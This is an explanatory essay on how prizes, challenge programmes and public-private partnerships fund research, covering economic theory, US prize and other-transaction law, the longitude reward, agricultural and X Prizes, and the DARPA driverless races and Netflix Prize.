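# Prizes, challenge programmes and public-private partnerships as ways to fund AI research

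## How prizes, challenge programmes and partnerships pay for research

Governments usually pay for research through grants and contracts. With a grant, a funder picks a proposal and covers the researchers' costs whether or not the work succeeds. Under a contract, a supplier agrees to deliver what the buyer specifies. Prizes, challenge programmes and public-private partnerships are three other ways to direct research at a chosen problem. All three are older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), and governments, charities and companies now use them for AI research, including research on whether AI systems are reliable and secure.

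A prize competition pays for a result that meets published criteria, regardless of who achieves it or how. The purse is the total prize money on offer. In a challenge programme, a funder organises work on one stated problem and may combine grants, staged contests, prizes and purchases. In a public-private partnership, government and companies share the costs, resources or risks of a research effort. In AI, the shared resource may be computing power or access to a company's models rather than cash.

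Economists also divide funding by when it is paid. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for effort before anyone knows the result, while pull funding pays only once a result exists. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) describes push mechanisms as subsidising research input and pull mechanisms as rewarding output. Prizes are pull funding, and so is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set standard.

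Challenge programmes often pay for both effort and results. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the Cyber Grand Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA took more than a hundred applications and cut the field to seven teams through three qualifying events. It gave each finalist $750,000 to build a machine that could find and patch software flaws on its own. The machines competed in 2016 for a $2 million first prize, and the Department of Defense later gave the winning team contracts worth $8 million and $45 million.

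| Tool | Who bears the risk of failure | Who chooses the method | What the funder must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | The researchers, in a proposal the funder accepts | Which people and ideas look promising |
| Contract | Buyer or supplier, depending on the payment terms | Largely the buyer, through its specification | What it wants and roughly how to get it |
| Prize | The entrants | The entrants | What counts as success, how to measure it and what it is worth |
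| Challenge programme | The funder for any work it pays for up front, entrants for the rest | The entrants, within the rules of each stage | The problem, and a test for each stage |
| Public-private partnership | Government and companies, in agreed shares | The partners together | Which problem the partners share and what each can contribute |

### What the funder knows

The economic case for funding research goes back to a 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow, which Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) restate in *Intellectual Property*. An invention is information, so a rival can copy it for much less than the inventor paid to produce it, and in a competitive market the inventor may not recover that cost. Arrow's argument shows why inventors need some reward, but not which kind they should receive.

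A government that knew the cost and value of every project would pick those with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery out of taxes. Patents would be a worse method, because they fund research through monopoly prices, which drive away some customers who would have paid what the product costs to make. The case for patents therefore depends on firms knowing something the government does not. Gallini and Scotchmer credit Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) with the first formal treatment of how such gaps in knowledge should guide the choice between patents, prizes and research contracts. Patents work well when only firms can judge costs and demand, because firms then screen the projects and lose money on their mistakes. When the sponsor knows what a result is worth, a prize can motivate just as much effort without the monopoly price.

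Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, object that models like Wright's assume everyone knows how spending turns into knowledge, which implies that ideas are never scarce. In practice, some ideas occur to only one person, and no sponsor could have posted a prize for them. Maurer and Scotchmer therefore distinguish targeted prizes, which a sponsor posts in advance with a performance standard, from blue-sky prizes, which judges award for merit that nobody specified. A retroactive prize, which is given for useful work already done and is meant to encourage more of it, can reward such an idea, but researchers cannot know beforehand what will win or how much it will pay.

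Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, arrange these considerations in a grid, with how much the buyer knows on one axis and whether the buyer should take on some of the risk on the other. Where it should, research grants suit a buyer with no specific objective, prizes suit one that knows its objective but not the solution, and procurement contracts suit one that knows both. Prizes count as sharing risk in comparison with patents. An inventor seeking a patent risks both that the research will fail and that nobody will buy the product. A prize removes the second risk by fixing the reward, but unlike a grant, it leaves entrants with the whole risk of technical failure.

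Their model also gives a range for a sensible prize. Suppose an innovator can pursue project X, which the funder wants, or its best alternative, Y. In simplified notation, a prize P makes sense only if

(1 − T) × (U_X − U_Y) − R_f > P > V_Y + C_X + R_i

The right-hand side is the least the innovator will accept: the profit available from Y, plus the cost of X, plus compensation for uncertainty about that cost. The left-hand side is the most the funder should pay. U_X − U_Y is how much more the funder values X than Y, R_f is the cost to the funder of taking over the revenue risk, and T is the probability that the innovator would have done X anyway. If X is worth $30 million more than Y to the funder, and there is an even chance that X would happen anyway, the most the funder should pay is $15 million before any allowance for risk. If X was certain to happen, no prize is worth offering. T accounts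 for additionality, the research that happens only because of the funding.

Prizes and grants also fail in different ways once the money is committed. A grant recipient could do little and keep the money. Gallini and Scotchmer answer that future grants depend on past results, so concern for reputation gives recipients some of the incentive a prize would. This helps less with newcomers, who have no reputation to lose. Prize entrants have to trust the sponsor, who can invent reasons to withhold payment or pay for the first passable entry just before a better one arrives. Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that a prize needs some measure of merit that a court could check, even a rough one.

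Theory gives no reason to expect any single funding tool to be best. Gallini and Scotchmer report that when several firms differ in efficiency and speed matters, the best scheme mixes fixed payments with prizes. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, reach a similar result for a buyer who needs an idea carried out as well as invented. Their best mechanism uses both a cash prize and the follow-on contract, favouring the innovator for that contract when the innovation is valuable enough. For partnerships, Maurer and Scotchmer point to matching funds. A company that must put in its own money has a reason to refuse ill-conceived projects, so requiring a match helps the government screen out projects it could not easily identify as poor on its own.

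### A $10 million prize, worked through

Suppose a funder offers $10 million for solving a problem. An attempt costs each team $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. If several teams succeed, each is equally likely to take the purse. Teams are risk-neutral, meaning that they enter whenever their expected winnings exceed their costs. With n teams, each one expects

($10 million ÷ n) × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

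| Teams | Expected winnings per team | Chance of at least one success | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 million | 20% | $2.0 million |
| 4 | $1.48 million | 59% | $5.9 million |
| 8 | $1.04 million | 83% | $8.3 million |
| 9 | $0.96 million | 87% | $8.7 million |

Eight teams enter, because a ninth would push each team's expected winnings below the $1 million cost. The funder has an 83% chance of getting its solution and an expected payout of about $8.3 million.

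Eight grants of $1 million would have bought the same eight attempts, with the same 83% chance of success, for $8 million. The prize shifts the cost of failure from the funder to the teams without making the research cheaper. If nobody succeeds, the funder keeps its $10 million and the teams lose $8 million between them.

A prize also leaves teams to select themselves, which can be an advantage. If half the teams asking for money have only a 5% chance of success, and they know this but the funder does not, eight grants split evenly between strong and weak teams would yield a success only 67% of the time. A prize would keep the weak teams out, because even with no rivals, a weak team would expect to win just $0.5 million after spending $1 million. This works only if teams judge themselves accurately, since overconfident ones will enter anyway.

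Small changes to the assumptions can make the prize the more expensive option. If teams are risk-averse and require an expected $1.5 million before spending $1 million, only three enter. The chance of success drops to 49%, and the funder expects to pay $4.9 million for $3 million of work. Teams must also raise their $1 million without knowing whether they will recover it. CSET credits competitions with low barriers to entry, which is fair for the paperwork but less so for the money a university group without capital would have to raise.

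A prize can also attract too many teams. The eighth entrant raises the chance of success by about four percentage points, which is worth $1 million only if a solution is worth about $24 million. If a solution is worth only the $10 million on offer, the efficient number of teams would be four. The other four enter because each counts the chance of beating a rival to the prize as a gain, even though the funder doesn't benefit from it. Brennan and colleagues suggest auctioning places in the contest or encouraging teams to merge and share information.

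A sponsor cannot avoid these sums by setting the purse near the cost of one attempt. Maurer and Scotchmer make the point with drug development, where the industry itself estimates that fewer than one effort in five succeeds. If only successes earn a reward, the reward must be at least five times the average cost of trying. Brennan and colleagues add that sponsors can learn even from an unclaimed prize, because it suggests the purse was too small and the near misses show the state of the art. But a single unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that the purse was too small. In the example above, the purse is large enough to draw eight capable teams and still goes unclaimed about one time in six.

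### AI assurance and AI security

AI assurance means measuring, testing and verifying AI systems so that others have grounds to trust them. One example is testing whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, rigorously enough that a regulator or customer can rely on the result. AI security means protecting AI systems, their weights and their infrastructure from theft, manipulation and misuse. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has in effect copied the model. Research on guarding them covers access controls, special-purpose hardware and confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it.

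Companies have reasons to pay for some AI assurance and security research. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects them to fix failures that cost them money directly, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad service, and notes that they need security to sell to regulated industries. Kraprayoon is more concerned about research that companies have less reason to fund. Basic research on how to predict a model's capabilities is expensive and brings in little immediate revenue, and, on Arrow's argument, competitors could use the findings too. Defences against a hostile state may take years to develop, and companies can fail to coordinate on them without a clear sign of demand. When many AI agents (models that act on their own) interact and cause harm together, it may be unclear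 who is liable, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent it.

This is an argument from incentives, and the memo does not measure how far spending falls short. The case is good for shared testing methods, which every developer can use and none can easily charge for, but weaker for protecting weights against ordinary thieves, because a company that loses its weights loses its product. A funder who ignores this difference will pay for work with a high T.

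Companies have a further reason to hold back on research when a government is the only likely customer. Once a company has spent the money, the government can bargain the price down to less than the research cost. Brennan and colleagues see a prize as one solution, because it commits the government to a minimum payment before the work begins.

Partnerships address another obstacle, the lack of access to advanced models and the computers needed to train them. *Science*, a report to the US president by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios (2026), notes that the companies training the most advanced models own supercomputers worth tens of billions of dollars. No university can match that. A prize could pay an academic team for a good test of such a model, but it would not by itself give the team access to the model.

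### The legal basis in the United States

US agencies need legal authority to fund research in these ways. For prizes, that authority comes from section 3719 of title 15 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010. Under the text on FindLaw, the head of any federal agency may award prizes competitively to stimulate innovation that could advance the agency's mission. The official version on govinfo lists several kinds of prize. A "point solution prize" rewards a solution to a well-defined problem. An exposition prize draws attention to a broad range of ideas, and a participation prize aims to change what contestants do or teach them new skills. Agencies may also devise other types. Some agencies, including the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Science Foundation, have additional prize powers, according to the Congressional Research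 Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*.

The law also partly addresses the problem of trust. According to PolicyRisk's summary, an agency must have the prize money available before it announces a contest, so entrants don't have to rely on Congress to provide it later. Private donors may contribute to the prize. An agency head must approve any award above $1 million, and a purse above $50 million requires 30 days' written notice to two congressional committees.

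Partnerships often rely on a different power, other transaction authority, which lets agencies make binding agreements that are not standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Halchin (2011), in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, found no definition of the term "other transaction" in statute or regulation. Only agencies that Congress has authorised may use this authority. MITRE's *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's* lists NASA, without restrictions, and the National Science Foundation, for the work of its technology directorate.

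The Department of Defense has two main versions, research agreements and prototype agreements. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Research Other Transactions* explains that research agreements can cover anything from basic to advanced research but, unlike prototype agreements, carry no authority for a follow-on production contract. This matters to a company deciding whether to take part, since later sales may be worth far more than the research money.

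An agreement may also cover a consortium, a group of organisations working on one area of technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes. Under the statute, work done through the research version of these agreements should not duplicate existing defence research. The government's share of the funding should also not exceed the other parties' where practicable, according to the wording in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), which prints the section under its former number. This funding condition is close to the matching rule that Maurer and Scotchmer recommend.

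### How much money is involved

Prizes remain a very small part of American research funding. Crawford and Wulkan counted 814 federal competitions between 2010 and 2020, with about $243 million in prize money. That was roughly 0.02% of the more than $1.3 trillion in federal research and development spending over the same period. Only 71 of the competitions concerned AI, with prizes totalling $21 million. The figures come from a government archive that Crawford and Wulkan know is incomplete, and the prize totals exclude spending on staff, venues and computing. For example, the $9 million DARPA spent on prizes for the Cyber Grand Challenge did not cover the venue or the machines.

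CSET found 27 federal competitions in AI and cybersecurity for 2024, worth $36.1 million. The Department of Defense ran 19 of them and offered $32.8 million of the total. CSET compares this with 17 competitions worth $5.8 million in 2020 and reports a 520% rise in the money on offer. The comparison looks unreliable because the 2020 competitions in Crawford and Wulkan's table are AI competitions, whereas the 2024 count also includes cybersecurity. Some of the growth may therefore come from a wider definition.

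The $243 million includes only what the government offered and omits what entrants spent, which in the example above was nearly as much as the expected payout. It therefore cannot show that competitions advance innovation at a fraction of the usual cost, although CSET also cites it as a sign of this. CSET's view that competitions can add to ordinary research funding but cannot replace it is better supported. The Congressional Research Service reports that experts hold the same view.

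The current US administration wants more prizes, challenges and public-private partnerships. In April 2025, Kratsios said that prizes, advance market commitments and fast grants could multiply the impact of public research money (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, 2025). A month later, he said that prizes, challenges and public-private partnerships "can multiply the impact of targeted federal dollars" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). He reasoned that industry now spends more than three times as much on research and development as the federal government does, so public money should either attract private money or fund work that private money will not. According to the 2026 report, pull funding works best when the goal is clear but the path to it is not, and it is poorly suited to open-ended, curiosity-driven research.

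A budget memorandum annexed to that report directs agencies to expand their use of prizes and to aim for at least three dollars of private investment for every federal dollar. The $10 million example falls far short of this, with $8 million of private spending against an expected payout of $8.3 million. To draw $30 million of private spending with the same purse, 30 teams would have to enter. Each could then expect only about $0.33 million in winnings, and would need another $0.67 million in sales, contracts or reputation to make the attempt worthwhile. Prizes can reach such ratios when there is a ready market for the winning technology, as there was for private spaceflight. Much of AI assurance is a candidate for public money because no such market is in sight. In that field, a three-to-one target may steer agencies towards problems that companies would have tackled anyway.

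## Prizes before AI: longitude, farm machinery and the X Prizes

Prizes have a much longer record outside AI than within it, though few people have studied that record carefully. The best-known case is the reward the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Sailors could work out their latitude from the sun and stars but had no reliable way to tell how far east or west they were. In 1707, about 2,000 people died when a British fleet mistook its course and struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly, according to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022).

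### The longitude reward

Parliament promised £10,000 for a method of finding longitude to within one degree, or 60 nautical miles, according to the text transcribed by Royal Museums Greenwich. The reward rose to £15,000 for accuracy within 40 nautical miles and £20,000 for accuracy within 30. The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Physics. Parliament did not prescribe a method, and it named commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the entries.

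According to Wise's *The Longitude Reward* (2015), half the reward was due when most of the commissioners agreed that a method worked for ships within 80 miles of shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. The commissioners could also spend up to £2,000 on experiments and pay smaller sums for useful methods that missed the targets.

The commissioners first met as a group in 1737, when they considered a clock by John Harrison, a clockmaker from a carpenter's family. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time at the home port can compare it with local time to work out the longitude. Harrison's decisive trial lasted 47 days. To stay within half a degree, or two minutes of time, over a voyage of that length, a clock could gain or lose no more than about two and a half seconds a day.

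The Board became a grant-maker long before anyone won the prize. Harrison asked for £500 to build a better clock and received half at once and half on delivery. More grants followed over the next two decades. *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017) gives their total as £4,000 by 1760, although the payments that Wise itemises add up to £3,250. Either figure is large compared with the Astronomer Royal's salary of £100 a year.

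Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, sailed to Barbados in 1764 and was 39.2 seconds out on arrival, about a third of the permitted error. Everyone agreed that it had met the standard for £20,000, but the Board did not pay. The 1714 Act asked for a method that was "Practicable and Useful at Sea" but prescribed a single voyage as the test. The Board worried that one watch might have done well by luck or that only Harrison could make one, and it wanted to know whether ordinary makers could produce such watches at a reasonable cost.

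A new Act in 1765 promised Harrison half the reward for explaining the watch and the other half once other people could make copies. He took H4 apart in front of a panel of experts that August and received £7,500, which with earlier advances made up the first £10,000. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall delivered a copy in January 1770, and the panel judged it identical to the original. Harrison appealed to Parliament and the King for the remainder, and Parliament granted him a further payment in 1773.

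One of the judges also had a stake in a rival method. Nevil Maskelyne, who became Astronomer Royal and so a commissioner in 1765, favoured finding longitude from the Moon's position among the stars. He tested H4 for ten months and reported that it could not be depended on. In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, Harrison accused him of suppressing some facts and misrepresenting others. *Law and Longitude* (Siegel, 2009) considers how a court might have ruled and finds that the Board read the statute reasonably and was not improperly biased.

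The Board was right to care about copies. Harrison's design never went into regular production, and John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw later gave the marine chronometer a form that workshops could make in quantity. But Harrison also had reason to complain, because the requirement for copies became explicit only after his watch had passed the published test. Maurer and Scotchmer advise that a prize needs a measure of merit a court could check. The half-degree limit fits this advice well, but the "practicable and useful" requirement came with no such measure.

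It is harder to establish how much invention the reward caused. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers. They argue that the prize drew in key inventors, that progress payments helped fund their research, and that patents, which the prize rules did not forbid, encouraged them to disclose their designs. An earlier draft, Nicholas (2015), reported that the timing of the progress payments did not systematically influence entry or patenting. The payments may still have funded Harrison's work, but this finding makes it harder to credit them with a wider increase in invention.

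Works in Progress is more sceptical about the £20,000. The commissioners rejected proposals for 23 years before one merited a meeting. Tobias Mayer, whose tables made the lunar method practical, was born after the 1714 Act and sent word of his results to Britain only 41 years after it passed. *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) finds that the Act prompted considerable activity, though much of it went into schemes under discussion before 1714. On this evidence, the reward mainly helped people carry out known ideas, and Harrison, at least, needed grants to do so.

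### A century of farm machinery

Researchers cannot tell from a single prize what would have happened without it. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) studied 15,032 inventions entered for prizes, and 1,986 awards, at the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. The Society published its list of prizes a year ahead and tested the machines in the field. In 1877 it withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none worked well enough, and awarded it a year later to an improved one.

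Brunt and colleagues sorted the inventions into twelve types of technology, matched them to British patents, and tested whether a type attracted more entries and patents in years when it had more prizes. The Society might have put its prizes where invention was already speeding up, so the most trustworthy estimates come from 1856 to 1872, when it rotated them among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Inventors were unlikely to have good ideas on the same cycle.

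| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash | +7% | No clear effect | Less than +1% |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | No clear effect | +8% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | No clear effect | +12% to +16% |

The evidence for an effect on entries is much stronger than the evidence for an effect on patents, which appears only in the rotation years. Brunt and colleagues also looked at patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention had some value. In the rotation years, each extra medal was associated with an 18% rise in these patents, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for cash prizes offered in the same category.

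They conclude that medals mattered more than money. Cash prizes averaged only about a third of the price of one machine, and makers complained that even winning did not cover their costs. Winners did gain the Society's approval, which helped to sell machines. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by about 23%, but making the average prize larger did not raise them. The comparison between medals and cash is rougher than it looks in the table, because adding one medal is not equivalent to doubling the cash. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, so the largest estimates are based on few cases.

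Inventors might have moved from one kind of machine to another to chase the prizes. In the 2011 draft, Brunt and colleagues found no significant tendency to switch and concluded that redirected effort could not explain the rise in patents, but in the abstract of the published article, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) allow that redirection explains part of the rise. Inventors may also have patented more because they were about to show their machines in public, or may have held back finished ideas until the year when prizes were offered for their kind of machine.

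Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, studied several thousand prizes from an older body, the Royal Society of Arts, which long refused to reward patented inventions. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017), Khan reports that the Society came to call its own efforts "futile" because of its hostility to patents, and turned to lobbying for patent reform. The agricultural society, by contrast, let inventors hold a patent and win a prize for the same machine. Together, the two records suggest that prizes work better alongside patents than in place of them. Galasso, Virag and Mitchell (2017) reach the same conclusion in a formal model in *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*.

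### The Automotive X Prize

The X Prize Foundation, founded by Peter Diamandis, made large public prizes popular again. Its Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. In 2010 the Edison2 team won $5 million of the prize with an ethanol-powered car, and two other teams shared the rest, according to Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE*.

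Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, followed the contest through observation, interviews and surveys, and found that it departed from economic theory on three points. The first was that the specification was hard to write. The organisers had to consult car engineers, environmental scientists and safety experts before they could settle on a numerical target, whereas in economic models the sponsor already knows what counts as success. Burstein and Murray, writing on Balkinization (2014), point out that in a small field some of the experts consulted may be future entrants.

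Economists usually model a prize as a payment that replaces a patent, but the winners of this prize kept their patents. Many entrants did not care much about winning and told the researchers that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). The 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, and three teams each spent more than they could have won.

The third was governance, meaning how the sponsor makes, changes and applies the rules. The organisers began with one class of vehicle and one race, and ended with two divisions and two additional races. Some entrants complained that the requirements kept changing, and others suspected that the organisers applied the flexible rules unevenly. Harrison had made much the same complaints. Burstein and Murray think such trouble is normal, because nobody can predict how a technology will develop while a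 contest is running. They recommend open rule-making and a proper way to settle disputes.

Running the contest was expensive too. Scientific American reported that Progressive had promised to pay the operating costs as well as the purse, and Diamandis told Congress that testing facilities and expertise from the US Department of Energy were critical to the contest's success. The Royal Agricultural Society's field trials were also expensive, costing about £2,000 a year in the late 1870s, while the cash prizes it awarded over the century averaged roughly £140 a show in 1871 prices.

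### One prize won, one unclaimed

The foundation's two space prizes show how much a prize's success depends on the size of the purse relative to the task. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne, designed by Burt Rutan and paid for by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, won the prize in October 2004. The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $30 million in total, including $20 million for the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video.

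| | Ansari X Prize | Google Lunar X Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Purse | $10 million | $30 million |
| Money behind the teams | More than $100 million spent by 26 teams | More than $300 million raised |
| Cost of one serious attempt | More than $20 million (SpaceShipOne) | About $100 million (the Israeli team SpaceIL) |
| Result | A team won in October 2004 | The main prizes expired unclaimed in March 2018 |

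Brunt and colleagues give the figure for Ansari spending, and the X Prize Foundation gives the fundraising total for the lunar prize. The foundation extended the lunar prize's deadline several times and paid about $6 million for intermediate milestones, but no team launched in time. SpaceIL's lander crashed on the Moon in April 2019, a year after the final deadline.

Allen spent at least twice what he could win, and SpaceIL spent about five times the first prize. A dedicated rocket launch alone could cost more than $20 million. Entering the lunar contest made sense only if a team expected other income, such as sponsorship or later contracts to carry cargo to the Moon, and investors had to believe in that income before the deadline. The two contests show why a sponsor should compare the prize money with the cost of a complete attempt, including anything entrants must buy from others, but they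 are too few to separate the effect of the prize money from the difficulty of landing on the Moon.

### How many entrants, and how tight a question

The automotive contest had 111 teams, which could be wasteful if they duplicated each other's work. In *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes*, the Congressional Research Service lists duplication among the main concerns about prizes. Murray responds that a sponsor who doesn't know what the solution will look like may want many different attempts.

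Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani tested this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), using 9,661 contests on the programming platform TopCoder. They found that contestants put in less effort when they had more rivals, because each was less likely to win. But adding contestants also made it more likely that one of them would find an exceptionally good solution.

Which effect was stronger depended on the problem. When the route to a good answer was fairly clear, extra entrants mostly discouraged one another, and the overall result got worse. When the problem was more uncertain, the discouragement was weaker and the best entry improved as the field grew. The entry calculation in the previous section left out discouragement by holding each team's chance of success at 20%. If competing in a field of twelve lowered that chance below about 14%, the sponsor would be less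 likely to get a solution than with eight teams at 20%. TopCoder's contests were short and required little investment to enter, so the direction of these findings is more likely to apply to a multi-year prize than their size.

A sponsor also has to decide how narrowly to state the problem. Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied this choice in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), using the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses, which are competitive grants rather than prizes. In conventional calls, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. In open calls, which ran alongside them, firms could propose anything they thought it might use. Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

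Winning an open award made a firm more likely to produce commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt its technology. Winning a conventional award had neither effect, though it made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme. The open calls also attracted newer firms with fewer ties to the military, but Howell and colleagues find evidence that this difference in applicants does not explain the whole effect.

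The Air Force study is mainly evidence against prescribing a product through long technical specifications when outside firms know more than the buyer about what is possible. It is weaker evidence against narrow goals, because part of the measured benefit was commercial and some things a military needs have no civilian market. The longitude commissioners also did well with a narrow goal and an open choice of method.

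### How much private money a prize brings in

Supporters of prizes often say that a purse attracts private spending worth many times its value. The Ansari contest seems to support this, since teams spent more than $100 million in pursuit of $10 million. As the entry calculation showed, teams that counted only on the purse would spend far less. These teams must have expected to earn money elsewhere, valued something other than money, or misjudged their chances.

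Estimates of the money a prize attracts also depend on what is counted. The lunar figure of $300 million is what teams raised, not what they spent, and it includes government contracts. *The catalytic effects of open innovation*, by Luminary Labs, a consultancy that runs such contests, estimates that 62 teams raised at least $630 million after taking part in challenges. Investors may have funded them because of the contest, or because good teams attract both prizes and investors. The size of the purse can also be uncertain. Diamandis (2009) puts the longitude purse at more than £100,000, five times the top reward in the 1714 Act.

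A fairer ratio would compare only the additional private spending with everything the sponsor paid. Suppose half of the $100 million in the Ansari contest would have gone into private spaceflight anyway, and that running the contest cost half as much as the purse. The ratio would then fall from ten to one to about 3.3 to one ($50 million against $15 million). Both assumptions are invented to show how much the ratio could shrink.

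The best direct evidence on whether an X Prize led to additional effort is Campbell's finding, in *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, that 35% of the automotive teams did not exist before the contest. Some of the others had been informal groups or had not worked on vehicles. This is good evidence that the prize brought in new people, but it doesn't measure how much additional money was spent, and engineers on a new team might otherwise have worked on efficient cars elsewhere. The large American carmakers, which had the most money to add, did not enter.

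Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, describes the basic difficulty in evaluating a prize as estimating how innovation would have developed without it. Brunt and colleagues could partly do this because the agricultural society rotated its prizes among types of machine, so each type had years with prizes and years without. None of the spending ratios for the X Prizes is based on such a comparison.

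## Driverless cars, film ratings and protein folding: three contests in machine learning

The most famous contests in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, have no comparison group either. Every contest offers a reward and measures entrants on the same task, but these three relied on the two to different degrees. DARPA offered millions of dollars for driverless vehicles, and the film company Netflix offered $1 million for better recommendations. CASP, a recurring test of methods for predicting the shapes of proteins, has never offered a large prize.

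### DARPA's driverless races

Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), few research groups were working on the problem, and their prototypes often moved very slowly because the software needed so much computation. DARPA wanted vehicles that could average 15 to 20 miles per hour. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, provided it took less than ten hours. Teams could not use federal money, so they and their sponsors paid the costs.

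Fifteen vehicles qualified for the race in March 2004, and none finished. The leader, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after 7.4 miles. One vehicle stopped at a football-sized rock, another drove into some wire, and a third flipped over at its first right-angle turn. Popular Science titled its account *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004).

The next day, DARPA announced a second race (DARPA, 2014). It still had the prize money, and it wanted more than a finisher. Its stated goals were to bring new people into the field and speed up the work, and it judged that the race had met them. Some of its evidence was weak, such as a count of more than 450 television news segments. The more than 200 e-mails it received about the next race within three weeks, before it had announced the date or conditions, were better evidence. DARPA approved a larger prize only after that, so the extra money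 cannot explain this interest.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets with traffic |
| Prize money | $1 million | $2 million | $3.5 million for the top three |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 met the time limit | 6 |
| Winner | None | Stanford University | Carnegie Mellon University, with General Motors |

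DARPA (2006) told Congress that 160 of the 195 applicants in 2005 were new teams. Stanford's winning vehicle, Stanley, was a Volkswagen with laser scanners, a camera and radar on its roof. DARPA concluded that every vehicle in the final was mechanically capable of finishing, so the race was largely a test of software, especially of programs that learned to tell drivable ground from obstacles. The organisers revealed the route two hours before the start and kept teams out of the area for ten weeks beforehand. The course therefore worked as a held-out test, one kept secret so that entrants cannot tune their work to it.

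Going from 7.4 miles to 132 in 19 months was a large advance, though the figures may overstate it. The two routes were different, and some teams may have needed more than the 13 months between DARPA's first conference for competitors and the 2004 race. DARPA spent about $7.8 million, nearly four times the prize, on running the second race, including visits to 118 teams, environmental surveys and a tracking network in the desert.

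DARPA held the third race, in 2007, on the streets of a former air base in California, where vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions in traffic that included human drivers. This time it also funded eleven teams to develop their vehicles, giving them up to $1 million each, according to The Future of Things' *DARPA's Urban Challenge 2007*. That could have come to $11 million in push funding, about three times the prize money, so the 2007 result is weak evidence of what a prize can achieve alone.

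People from the winning teams went on to build much of the industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, technical director of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007, later ran the project, which became Waymo. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

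Team DAD won nothing in 2005, when it came twelfth after covering 26 miles, but it produced an important component, a rotating laser that scanned in every direction. The team's founder, David Hall, sold the scanner through his company Velodyne, and most of the vehicles that finished the 2007 contest carried one.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. It promised $1 million to the first team that could predict other ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The measure was root mean squared error (RMSE):

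RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Two predictions that are each one star out give an RMSE of 1, while one perfect prediction and one that is two stars out give 1.41.

*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that predicting each film's average rating for everyone gave an error of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525, and the target was 0.8572. Contestants submitted predictions for 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had withheld. Netflix posted each team's score on half of them, the quiz set, on a public leaderboard, but awarded the prize based on the other half, the test set. Contestants did not know which ratings belonged to which half, so they could not improve their chances by tuning their systems to the leaderboard.

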